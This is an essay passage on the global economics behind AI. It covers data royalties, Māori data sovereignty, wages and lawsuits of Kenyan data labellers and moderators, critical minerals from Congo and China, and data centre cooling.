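Suppose that OpenAI paid for its data. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same rate for the end of the following month. Assign a tenth of that, $5 billion, to data. The tenth is arbitrary. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people use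 the internet (ITU (2026) counts 76 per cent of humanity). Each would get:

$5,000,000,000 ÷ 6,300,000,000 ≈ $0.79 a year

Handing over the entire revenue would raise the payment to about $8. The result is similar for Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, a tenth of which is $1.08 per user. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it had no operating profit to share.

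An equal split favours poorer countries, because little of the text comes from them. African sites account for about 1.3 per cent of the pages that Common Crawl can place on a continent. That share of the $5 billion is $67 million, or less than 5 cents for each of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people.

These numbers count against the claim that data royalties would make poor countries rich, but most critics make a different argument. Couldry and Mejias say the harm lies in unequal power over how companies extract, store, process and apply data. A 79-cent payment would not let its recipient find out what a model had learned about her or stop a police force from using the model. It also would not remove her writing from the model, because training has spread it across billions of parameters.

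The sum is small because so many people contributed, which is also why none of them can bargain alone. OpenAI loses nothing if one person in Accra withholds her forum posts. Prebisch's farm labourers had the same problem when cotton prices fell, while unions protected the mill workers. The pooled African share, $67 million a year, would pay for many recordings in African languages if an organisation had the standing to collect it and the power to withhold data until the developer paid.

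By 2023 investors had put $32 billion of venture capital into companies that prepare training data. According to a World Bank report, 56 per cent of it went to companies in the United States, 17 per cent to China and 3 per cent to India. Investment in most poorer countries was negligible.

The control argument also has a weakness. If every contributor could veto the use of her data, nobody could build a general-purpose model, and the billions of people who might use one would go without. Control is easier to defend when a group can decide together how a particular body of data is used.

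### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from the far north of New Zealand in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy nearly wiped out. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of archive recordings, many of native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so the station decided to build a speech recogniser, with money from a New Zealand fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

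The station first explained the project to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. It needed many more voices, so it ran a public campaign. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. The resulting system transcribes te reo Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 per cent, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, cites *Time* magazine's judgement that the system did better than similar attempts by large technology companies.

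Gazibara recounts in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that technology companies then offered to buy the rights to the data, and that Te Hiku refused. Te Hiku Media shares its tools under its *Kaitiakitanga License* (*kaitiakitanga* means guardianship). Under the licence, people who upload recordings to Te Hiku's transcription service remain the guardians of those recordings, and nobody may use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Kukutai (2024) adds that users may not use the underlying software for surveillance or tracking. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Te Hiku technologist Mahelona (2022) lists building Māori capability and returning benefits to the source community among the licence's aims.

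Te Hiku's terms also let it train its own models on what learners share through its pronunciation app, much as OpenAI does with conversations. Unlike OpenAI, Te Hiku promises to use the data only in line with Māori custom and to promote the language, and its users are largely the people it answers to.

A New Zealand government innovation lab made the licence the default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. But the licence binds only those who get their data from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. It counted more than 1,300 of those hours as te reo Māori, over four times what the campaign had gathered, although its automatic language labels were often wrong. Te Hiku published a critique calling Whisper another case study in colonisation. However,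 OpenAI let anyone download the model for free, so the line about selling the language back only partly fits this case.

Communities that keep control of their data still need computers to use it. The Māori computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has held back a Māori voice model from public release while he discusses its guardianship with three tribes. The model runs on a year of hosting and computing power that a Wellington company donated.

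Te Hiku's page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* refers readers to the principles of Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data network. These principles, from 2018, are one version of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about themselves, no matter who collected it. They define Māori data as information from or about Māori people or their language, culture, resources or environment. They call for free, prior and informed consent, Māori control from collection to reuse, and storage in New Zealand where possible. The CARE principles, which an international Indigenous alliance issued in 2019, are more general: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

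Scraping meets hardly any of these requirements. Ordinary privacy law does not meet them all either, because it protects individuals, and Te Mana Raraunga holds that a group's rights prevail over its members' rights in some contexts. A tribe with recognised leaders can make that claim with some authority. It is less clear who could make it for the tens of millions of people who speak Swahili across several countries. If their governments made it, some would misuse their citizens' data, as Egypt's government reportedly wanted to do with Free Basics.

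## Data workers in low-wage countries

People who do data work for a living often don't know who wants their work or why, unlike the elders who read phrases aloud for Te Hiku Media. Some label data, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian in a video so that a car's software learns to recognise pedestrians. Some write questions and the answers a chatbot should give, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Others read two replies and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot.

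The most notorious job is filtering, in which workers tag violent or sexual material so that software can learn to block it. Content moderators for social networks do similar work, and their decisions also train automatic filters, so critics of AI companies rely heavily on evidence about them. But these workers are the worst-affected part of the workforce, and people who do other tasks, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in images, seldom have to view violent material.

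### One passage of text and its price

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, to label examples for a filter that would recognise descriptions of violence, hate and sexual abuse. Billy Perrigo of *TIME* reported in January 2023 that the contracts were worth about $200,000 in total and paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the analysts who checked their work took home up to $2. Workers told Perrigo that they got through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. *Queering the Audits* (2026), which examines how AI harms queer people, cites his report for the figure of less than $2 an hour.

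At 200 passages a shift, OpenAI paid Sama about 56 cents per passage, of which a labeller on the lowest rate received 6 cents. Sama disputed this, saying that the target was 70 passages and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, which would raise their share from 11 to 30 per cent. It also said that the hourly rate of $12.50 had to cover its offices, staff benefits, analysts and team leaders. How much of the other 50 cents was profit is not publicly known.

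Labellers often cannot name the company whose model they are training, because contractors use code names for projects and make staff sign non-disclosure agreements. Former Sama workers have filed in court an exit form that bars them from discussing the company or its work for five years, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). They also say the system showed them logging in from abroad when they were in Kenya, and one argues that the foreign servers were meant to leave them without recourse.

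Companies need some of this secrecy to protect unreleased products and users' private pictures. But a worker who does not know who the client is cannot find out what it pays or complain to it about the contractor. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) works around this secrecy by using the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them.

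### What researchers have found

There is little empirical data on what data workers earn. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, gives this as its reason for starting a survey with a Kenyan workers' group in *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. Most of the other evidence comes from interviews, journalism and court papers.

In one of the more careful studies, *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (2025), Rahman and Sultana spent eight months with online freelancers in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh, interviewed 34 people and watched almost 60 hours of training classes. Fifteen of the 34 did data annotation, and others designed graphics or built websites. Only eight had a university degree. The interviewees complained of low and unreliable pay, and of clients who banned them from showing finished work in their portfolios or threatened to sue them for claiming it as their own.

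Data workers' neighbours often saw the work as a prestigious technology job. To get into it, people rented computers by the shift in internet cafés and followed video tutorials in languages they barely knew. Rahman and Sultana recruited partly through training centres, so their sample may include more hopeful people than usual. Some freelancers posed as Americans, using borrowed identity documents and software that hid their location. This suggests that clients pay less for the same work from Dhaka, or are less willing to hire people there.

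Reports from other countries describe similar problems. In 2023 the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 Filipinos who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, and all but two said it had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in 2022 that labelling platforms had recruited heavily in Venezuela during its economic collapse, when even very low pay in dollars was attractive. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigate their own workplaces and choose the questions themselves. None of these samples is random, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problems are.

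The evidence on psychological harm is stronger, although it comes from a lawsuit. Ian Kanyanya, who heads mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety or depression. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of those examined had severe or extremely severe PTSD, which lasted at least a year after they left. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. The moderators' employer had cut the time for judging each item from 70 seconds to 50.

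These moderators want compensation, and Kanyanya had no comparison group. Some may also have brought trauma with them. One, a former university science teacher, said he came across his friends' faces within weeks of starting the job (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). But selection cannot explain the whole result. Even if all 187 claimants whom Kanyanya did not examine were well, about 60 per cent of the group would still have severe PTSD. The group includes most of the moderators who lost their jobs when the office closed.

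### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, filed the first case in May 2022 against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. He alleged human trafficking, union busting and poor mental health support. As Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Meta decided in January 2023 to close the moderation office that Sama ran for it, and in March 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They also accused Meta of telling its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

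Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Kenyan judges rejected both arguments. One called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead. Meta then asked the labour court to wait while it appealed to the Supreme Court, but the judge refused, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

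In April 2026 the court summoned a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses for cross-examination. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a hearing date, almost four years after Motaung sued. Thirty more former Sama workers sued in August 2026, some over footage from Meta's smart glasses that they had labelled to train its AI. They want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). Meta, Sama and Majorel had denied the earlier claims and said that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health.

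Kenya's judges have claimed authority over Meta, one of the world's largest companies, which does not fit the picture of a powerless country. The government has been less eager to assert that authority. In December 2024, President William Ruto told outsourcing companies that nobody would take them to court again. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side. This resembles the kind of pressure Nkrumah described, since Meta can influence Kenya without giving orders if Kenya fears that the company will leave.

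### A good job by local standards

Defenders of data work can argue that it compares well with other work in Kenya. More than four in five Kenyan jobs outside small farming are informal, with no contract and no sick pay. From 2022 the legal minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 15,200 shillings a month. Facebook moderators told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, about four times that minimum.

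Odongo gives a much lower figure of 21,000 shillings a month, but also an hourly wage of $2.20, or about 55,000 shillings for a full-time month. The lower figure may be basic pay before bonuses. Perrigo reported the same basic pay for the labellers on OpenAI's contract, and their take-home pay was below $1.52 an hour, then the legal minimum for a Nairobi receptionist. So the moderators' wages look good by local standards, unlike the labellers'.

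In their court papers, the moderators compare their $2.20 an hour with the $18 to $20 paid in other countries. A dollar buys roughly three times as much in Kenya as in the United States, so the gap in purchasing power is closer to threefold than eightfold. The gap is wider with some American moderators, since 11 of the 19 in the American sample of *I've Seen Enough* (2025) earned at least $90,000 a year. Economists at MIT ran a randomised trial with Sama in Nairobi and reported in 2021 that applicants who received Sama's training and a job referral were later more likely to have work, and earned more, than applicants who received neither. The trial is better evidence on earnings than any interview, but it did not settle how moderation affects mental health.

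Workers can also lose pay or their jobs when a contract ends. After Sama ended its work for OpenAI early, in February 2022, it moved most of the labellers to lower-paying projects, and others lost their jobs. In early 2026, Sama workers told Swedish newspapers that they had received footage from Meta's smart glasses of people using the toilet and having sex. Within two months Meta ended the contract, and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

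Content moderators in Europe can also lose their jobs when a client ends a contract, but they have more protection. Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when Meta ended its contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the main unions agreed on terms for those workers, and that a smaller union is now asking a court to cancel the layoffs.

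Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, offered a weaker defence of its pay, saying that much higher pay would "distort local labor markets" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). A company can lure teachers and nurses away from more useful work by paying more, but 1,108 jobs are too few to move wages in a city of more than four million people.

### A voluntary bargain can still be exploitative

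If data work is the best job on offer, it is hard to see whom the employer has wronged. Few people would accuse a company of exploitation for hiring nobody in Nairobi, even though it does nothing for the city's poor, so it seems odd to blame one that hires there at wages people prefer to their alternatives.

An English court faced a similar puzzle in 1903. The master of a tug had found a ship in danger and demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, and both sides gained, but the court threw out the bargain as extortionate and awarded £200 instead. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discusses the case in *Exploitation* (1996) and concludes that a deal can be voluntary, good for both sides and still exploitative. He argues that the fair price is roughly what a competitive market would set, and the tug's master could charge far more because no other tug was in sight.

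By this test data workers' wages may well be fair, because many contractors hire in Nairobi and many people want the jobs. Critics need a different standard, such as the philosopher Ruth Sample's. She holds that it is wrong to profit from people's need when that need comes from injustice. On this view, a company can't defend a wage by showing that it is the going rate in a country that colonial rule left poor. Much ordinary trade would also be wrong on this view, including most of the coffee and clothing that rich countries import.

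OpenAI could have afforded this contract at American rates, which makes the critics' case easier to argue. Its $200,000 paid for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Raising take-home pay for all those hours from the lowest rate, $1.32, to $18 would have added less than $270,000. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in the same month that Perrigo's report appeared. The difference in pay would matter more to a developer that buys millions of hours.

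Consent also requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can leave. One moderator told the court that nobody had warned him what he would see. On his first day he watched footage of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, making five men dig their own graves and then killing them. He stayed because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. Foreign moderators who lost the job could also lose their right to live in Kenya. The claimants call this forced labour, although nobody conscripted them as colonial governments conscripted workers.

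Wage comparisons do not address this complaint, because a moderator who is glad of the salary can still have a claim against an employer who hid the danger. In his case, Motaung seeks the mental health support that Facebook offers its employees in other countries. Providing it would be a small expense compared with the harm.

### Unions and the new international standard

Workers who hold out for better terms individually lose the job to the next applicant, so they have started to organise. In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in Nairobi. The Data Labelers Association followed, also in Kenya, and 339 people joined in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. The association is drafting a code of conduct for employers. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association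 speaks up for invisible workers* quotes one of the association's leaders as saying that the contractor CloudFactory is already willing to offer longer contracts and better pay.

Clients can move data work to another country, which limits the power of national unions. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026) reports that a new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect workers across borders and support them in disputes.

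In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 193, which sets minimum standards for platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The convention binds only countries that ratify it, which must protect every platform worker's right to join a union and to work safely. If an automated system suspends a worker's account, the worker can demand an explanation and a review involving a human.

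The convention is weakest on pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments only have to consider one for the self-employed, and many platforms classify their workers that way. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States, where most of the clients are, voted against it, and Bangladesh, which promotes platform work as a route to development, abstained.

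*Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) may also exclude companies like Sama. It defines a platform as an entity that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies and automated decision-making, and an office with salaried staff and human supervisors might not qualify.

### Expert raters and automation

Much of the data work that people are organising around is disappearing. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 could label content according to the company's rules, less than two years after hiring Sama to label text for a filter. That year, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than online crowd workers, for less than a third of a cent each. Sama's labellers had earned about 6 cents per passage. Their passages were longer, but lower wages could not have closed a gap that large.

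Developers still pay people, but increasingly for knowledge that their models lack. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard problems and judge the answers. Many of these specialists are in rich countries, and they are often paid $50 an hour or more. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would hire ten times as many specialists. Rich countries have badly paid data workers too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers American data workers' low wages, unpaid training and fear of training AI to take over people's jobs.

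The tasks left for ordinary workers may be worse than those that are automated. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that, as software takes over routine labelling, people increasingly handle complex and sensitive material, such as hate speech, accounts of trauma and attempts to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. There could then be far fewer data jobs, with higher average pay but more harm to the workers who do them.

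Cheap labour from poor countries helped to build frontier AI models, but developers need less of it each year, which weakens the claim that frontier AI depends on it. A strike by workers who label pedestrians in images would therefore put little pressure on developers. Workers have more leverage where models are still weak. For example, a company that wants to detect incitement in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, still needs people who can read it.

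## Minerals for chips and data centres

AI chips are mostly silicon, which comes from quartz and is abundant, but the equipment around them needs scarcer materials. Copper carries the power, tantalum goes into the capacitors that steady a processor's voltage, and tin goes into solder. Power electronics and some fast chips contain gallium, optical fibres contain germanium, and the magnets in hard drives and fans contain rare earths, a group of 17 similar metals. Backup batteries contain lithium and sometimes cobalt.

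The country that mines a metal is often not the one that refines it. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), one of the US Geological Survey's yearly summaries, estimates that China mined about 8 per cent of the world's copper in 2025 and refined 48 per cent. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the largest refining country for each of the energy-related minerals the agency tracks supplied 70 per cent on average in 2025. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for most of the others.

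The table compares mining with refining. Most of its figures come from the Geological Survey's other summaries: Friedline's *Tantalum* (2026) and *Tin* (2026), Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026), Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026) and Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). For rare earths, the mining share comes from Andaman Partners' *Rare Earths Remain a China-Controlled Supply Chain Despite Diversification Efforts* (2026), and the refining share is an IEA figure that Enlit reports.

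| Mineral | Mining in 2025 | Refining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12% | China 48%, Congo 10% |
| Tantalum | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16%, Nigeria 16% | China is the main source of US metal imports |
| Tin | China 24%, Indonesia 21%, Peru 11%, Congo 9% | China, about half |
| Gallium | By-product of aluminium and zinc ores | China 99% of the crude metal |
| Germanium | By-product of zinc ore and coal | China leads, but reliable figures are lacking |
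| Rare earths | China 69% | China 85%, down from over 90% in 2023 |
| Lithium | Australia leads | China leads |
| Cobalt | Congo 73%, Indonesia 14% | China leads |

("Congo" here is the Democratic Republic of Congo.)

### How much of the demand comes from AI

Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops, though critics of AI often point to Congolese cobalt. The Cobalt Institute, an industry body, attributes more than 40% of demand to electric vehicles alone. Lithium demand comes mainly from vehicles and energy storage.

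The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres would account for about 2 per cent of world demand for copper in 2030, a little over 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium. AI's own share must be smaller, because data centres also do other work, such as storing photographs and running payrolls. The Geological Survey's summaries don't include data centres' share of demand for tin or tantalum. Friedline reports that 11 per cent of the tin used in the United States went into solder, but that figure covers solder for every kind of product.

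For cobalt, a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the world adds 20 gigawatts of data centres a year, that each has batteries for five minutes at full power, and that every battery contains 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour:

20,000,000 kW × 1/12 hour × 0.2 kg ≈ 333 tonnes

Mines produced about 310,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, so this is roughly 0.1 per cent of output. The real share is probably lower, since many backup batteries are lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate, which contain no cobalt. Tantalum or copper would be a better example of AI's use of Congolese metals.

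### The copper in one megawatt

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion. At the lower figure, a megawatt costs $50 million. A Microsoft data centre in Chicago reportedly contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. It is an older building, so an AI data centre may need more. Copper averaged $4.40 a pound in London in 2025, according to Flanagan, or about $9,700 a tonne:

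27 × $9,700 ≈ $262,000

$262,000 ÷ $50,000,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent

Even if the price of copper doubled, the metal would make up only about 1 per cent of a data centre's cost. Congo mines 14 per cent of the world's copper, so its average contribution is worth less than $40,000 per megawatt, before subtracting the mining companies' costs. The tantalum market is even smaller. All the tantalum ore mined worldwide in 2025 was worth about $550 million at that year's price of $180 per kilogram of oxide, or 1 per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

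So no country will get rich by selling minerals to AI companies at these prices. But the companies could pay much more with little effect on their total costs, just as OpenAI could have paid its Kenyan labellers much more.

The mineral exporter with the most leverage over AI hardware is China, itself one of the two great powers. American companies imported only about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025, but gallium gives China a lot of leverage because almost all of the world's crude supply comes from there and some military chips have no good substitute for it. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. Although it suspended the ban for one year in November 2025, the ban drove the price to about $2,100 a kilogram in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). China's controls on rare earths in April 2025 forced some car factories to cut production or shut down temporarily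 (Electric Energy Online, 2026).

### Coltan and the war in eastern Congo

Congo's cobalt and copper come from the south-east, where mostly foreign companies run large mines under government licences. Its tantalum ore, known as coltan, comes from the east, about 1,000 kilometres away, where people dig it by hand in a war zone.

The rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, the largest coltan site, in April 2024. United Nations investigators say Rwanda supports M23, and estimated that the group was collecting about $800,000 a month from taxing Rubaya's coltan. Rwanda denies supporting the rebels or profiting from Congolese minerals.

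Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about abuses at Rubaya and at a gold mine farther south. Sixteen of them described M23 fighters or guards torturing or mistreating miners and civilians, according to *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026). Amnesty documented the deaths of 18 miners, ten of whom were allegedly beaten to death. The interviews are too few to show how common such killings are. Far more people have died in landslides and collapses at mines. A landslide at Rubaya in January 2026 killed about 200 people, and a collapse in March killed at least 200 more.

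Amnesty estimates that Rubaya produces about 15 per cent of the world's coltan. The campaign group Global Witness traced this coltan for a year and concluded in June 2026 that thousands of tonnes had entered the supply chains of large technology and car companies, according to allAfrica's *RDC* (2026). Some of it is apparently labelled as Rwandan, and *De Rubaya à Bruxelles, la filière opaque du coltan étiqueté « Rwanda »* reports that Amnesty has raised this problem with the European Union. The Geological Survey's figure for Rwandan mining may therefore include Congolese coltan. Once a refinery has mixed ore from several mines, nobody can tell which mine supplied the coltan in an AI server.

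Congo's government bans trade in minerals from many eastern mines, but it can't enforce the ban where M23 is in control. In June 2025, Congo and Rwanda signed a US-mediated peace agreement that called for an end to support for armed groups. Amnesty's report covers abuses up to March 2026.

This is the worst suffering in the supply chain, but it fits the AI colonialism critique badly. Congolese rebels run the mine and, if United Nations investigators are right, their backers are in a neighbouring African state. American and Chinese companies are accused of buying the metal without finding out where it came from, which is a serious charge of complicity but not of colonial rule.

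### Export limits on cobalt

Industrial mines produce most of Congo's cobalt, but many thousands of people also dig for it by hand, often on company land. UNICEF estimated in 2014 that about 40,000 children worked in the mines of southern Congo. In November 2025, at least 32 people died at the Kalando mine when a makeshift bridge collapsed.

Congo produces nearly three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt, and its government has tried to set the price, unlike Prebisch's cotton growers, who had to accept the market price. It banned exports in February 2025, when cobalt was very cheap, and replaced the ban with quotas in October. Ewing puts the quotas at up to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, compared with the roughly 230,000 tonnes the country mines a year.

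Congo's government then tightened the rules. Exporters lost any cobalt quota for the first half of 2026 that they had not used by 30 June, and a state-controlled entity received it (Reuters, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026). An order of 29 June banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, which are crushed and enriched ores, to force companies to process them in Congo (Reuters, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the government stopped all cobalt exports again, and it will review the ban after four months (MiningMX, *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse*, 2026).

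MiningMX also has the figures needed to judge the policy. Congo exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, about 42 per cent of what it had exported in the same months of 2024. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the half-refined form that Congo mainly sells, more than quadrupled, then almost halved from its peak in April. Set the old volume and the old price at 100 each. At the peak, Congo was selling 42 units at more than 400, which brings in at least 1.7 times the old revenue. By November, with the price a little above 200, revenue was slightly below the old level. (This treats exports as steady from month to month and takes the low point as the old price.)

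Congo earned more for a while by selling less, and by November it was earning roughly the same as before while keeping more than half of its cobalt. That is a much better result than Prebisch's theory would predict for a seller of raw materials. It may not last, because MiningMX expects the new ban to help Indonesia, the second-largest producer, and carmakers can also use batteries made with iron and phosphate, which need no cobalt. The IEA expects the quotas to widen the gap between cobalt supply and demand, which would keep prices up but also give buyers more reason to switch.

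Most of the extra money does not go to the Congolese state. The largest quotas belong to the Chinese company CMOC, the Swiss company Glencore and Luxembourg-based Eurasian Resources Group. The government collects a 10 per cent royalty on cobalt and other taxes. The export bans also cover people who dig by hand, who have no other mine to fall back on when traders stop buying. The quotas are pushing mining companies towards copper, as Ncube (2026) reports in *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*. Congo has less power over the copper market because it mines only a seventh of the world's copper.

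Congo mines half of the world's tantalum, which comes from coltan ore. That share is large enough to influence the price, but the government cannot set a quota for the coltan mines at Rubaya while the M23 rebel group holds them.

### The minerals agreement with the United States

On 4 December 2025 Congo signed a strategic partnership with the United States. It gives American investors the first chance to bid on designated mineral projects, the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026). According to Oeil d'Afrique's *RDC-USA : neuf mois de priorité pour les entreprises américaines* (2026), this priority lasts up to nine months for each project, and Congo agreed to change its tax law within a year.

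A foreign power that gets a say in a country's tax law comes close to what Nkrumah meant by neocolonialism. Congo was also bargaining from a weak position. M23 had taken the two largest cities of eastern Congo early in 2025, and President Félix Tshisekedi had offered the Americans minerals while asking for their help with security. However, Congo had an alternative to the Americans. China is already its main partner in minerals, and Congo's mines minister said in February 2026 that the country would look for other partners if the American plan failed.

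After a year, the United States has received more than it has delivered. According to a Radio France Internationale report in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a first cargo of Congolese copper has reached the American minerals reserve, and Congo has reformed its taxes and signed a concession for the railway towards the Angolan port of Lobito. Work to repair the line has yet to begin, and the planned Inga 3 dam still lacks financing. Officials from both countries met in Paris on 5 November 2026 to review the agreement but published no investment amount or timetable, according to The Rio Times' *US and Congo Review Minerals Pact* (2026). The Congolese government was more positive in its anniversary press release, *U.S. and DR Congo Commemorate One Year of Washington Accords* (2026), saying that commitments had been met and investment was rising.

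The United States has made similar arrangements with other African and developing countries. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 54 members of Congress wrote to the Trump administration in August 2026, saying these deals could undermine human rights, environmental protection and local development. The United States has also organised the buyers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips, with Japan, South Korea and other allies. No African country was among the first to sign.

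### Processing at home and local incomes

Congo refines most of the copper it mines but is far poorer than Chile and Peru, which refine much less of theirs. Flanagan estimates that in 2025 Congo mined 3.2 million tonnes and refined 2.8 million, while Chile refined about a third as much as it mined and Peru an eighth. The World Bank estimated in 2024 that nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Critics often describe producers as sellers of cheap ore who would escape that position if they processed it themselves, but copper plants employ few people for the money they cost, and foreign companies own most of them.

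Indonesia is the usual example of success, although its nickel goes mainly into stainless steel and car batteries. It banned exports of nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. Chinese companies that wanted the nickel had to build smelters there, and Indonesia now refines more of it than any other country. According to government figures, exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization and won, but Indonesia kept the ban and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no sitting judges to hear the case. A colony could not have done this, because the buyers' government would have set its export rules.

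However, not all export revenue becomes local income. The research group C4ADS found in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity, and many smelters have had long tax holidays. In North Maluku, one of the main nickel provinces, Indonesia's statistics agency recorded economic growth of more than 20 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, while the poverty rate stayed a little above 6 per cent. In Central Sulawesi, the other centre of the industry, the poverty rate fell from 13.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.8 per cent in 2024, faster than the national rate. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the ban, and Indonesia's poverty line is so low that a household can gain a good deal without crossing it. Still, if most of the new income had stayed in North Maluku, poverty there should have fallen sharply.

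## Electricity, water and land used by data centres

Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025 and may use 3 per cent by 2030, according to projections cited in *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026). Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and the servers fail if the heat stays in the building. A data centre's water use depends mostly on how its operator removes that heat.

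### How operators cool a data centre

In a typical large data centre, air or liquid carries heat from the servers to a loop of chilled water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. Many operators use cooling towers, which spray the warm water down through a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Other operators use dry coolers, in which fans blow outside air over closed pipes and no water evaporates.

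Dry cooling usually takes more electricity than water cooling, especially on hot days, when the operator has to run refrigeration machines because the outside air is too warm. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites company reports that water-cooled data centres use 25 to 35 per cent less electricity than air-cooled ones. Newer AI servers may narrow this gap because some can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C. Masanet estimates that a dry cooler could then cope with outside air of up to 40°C.

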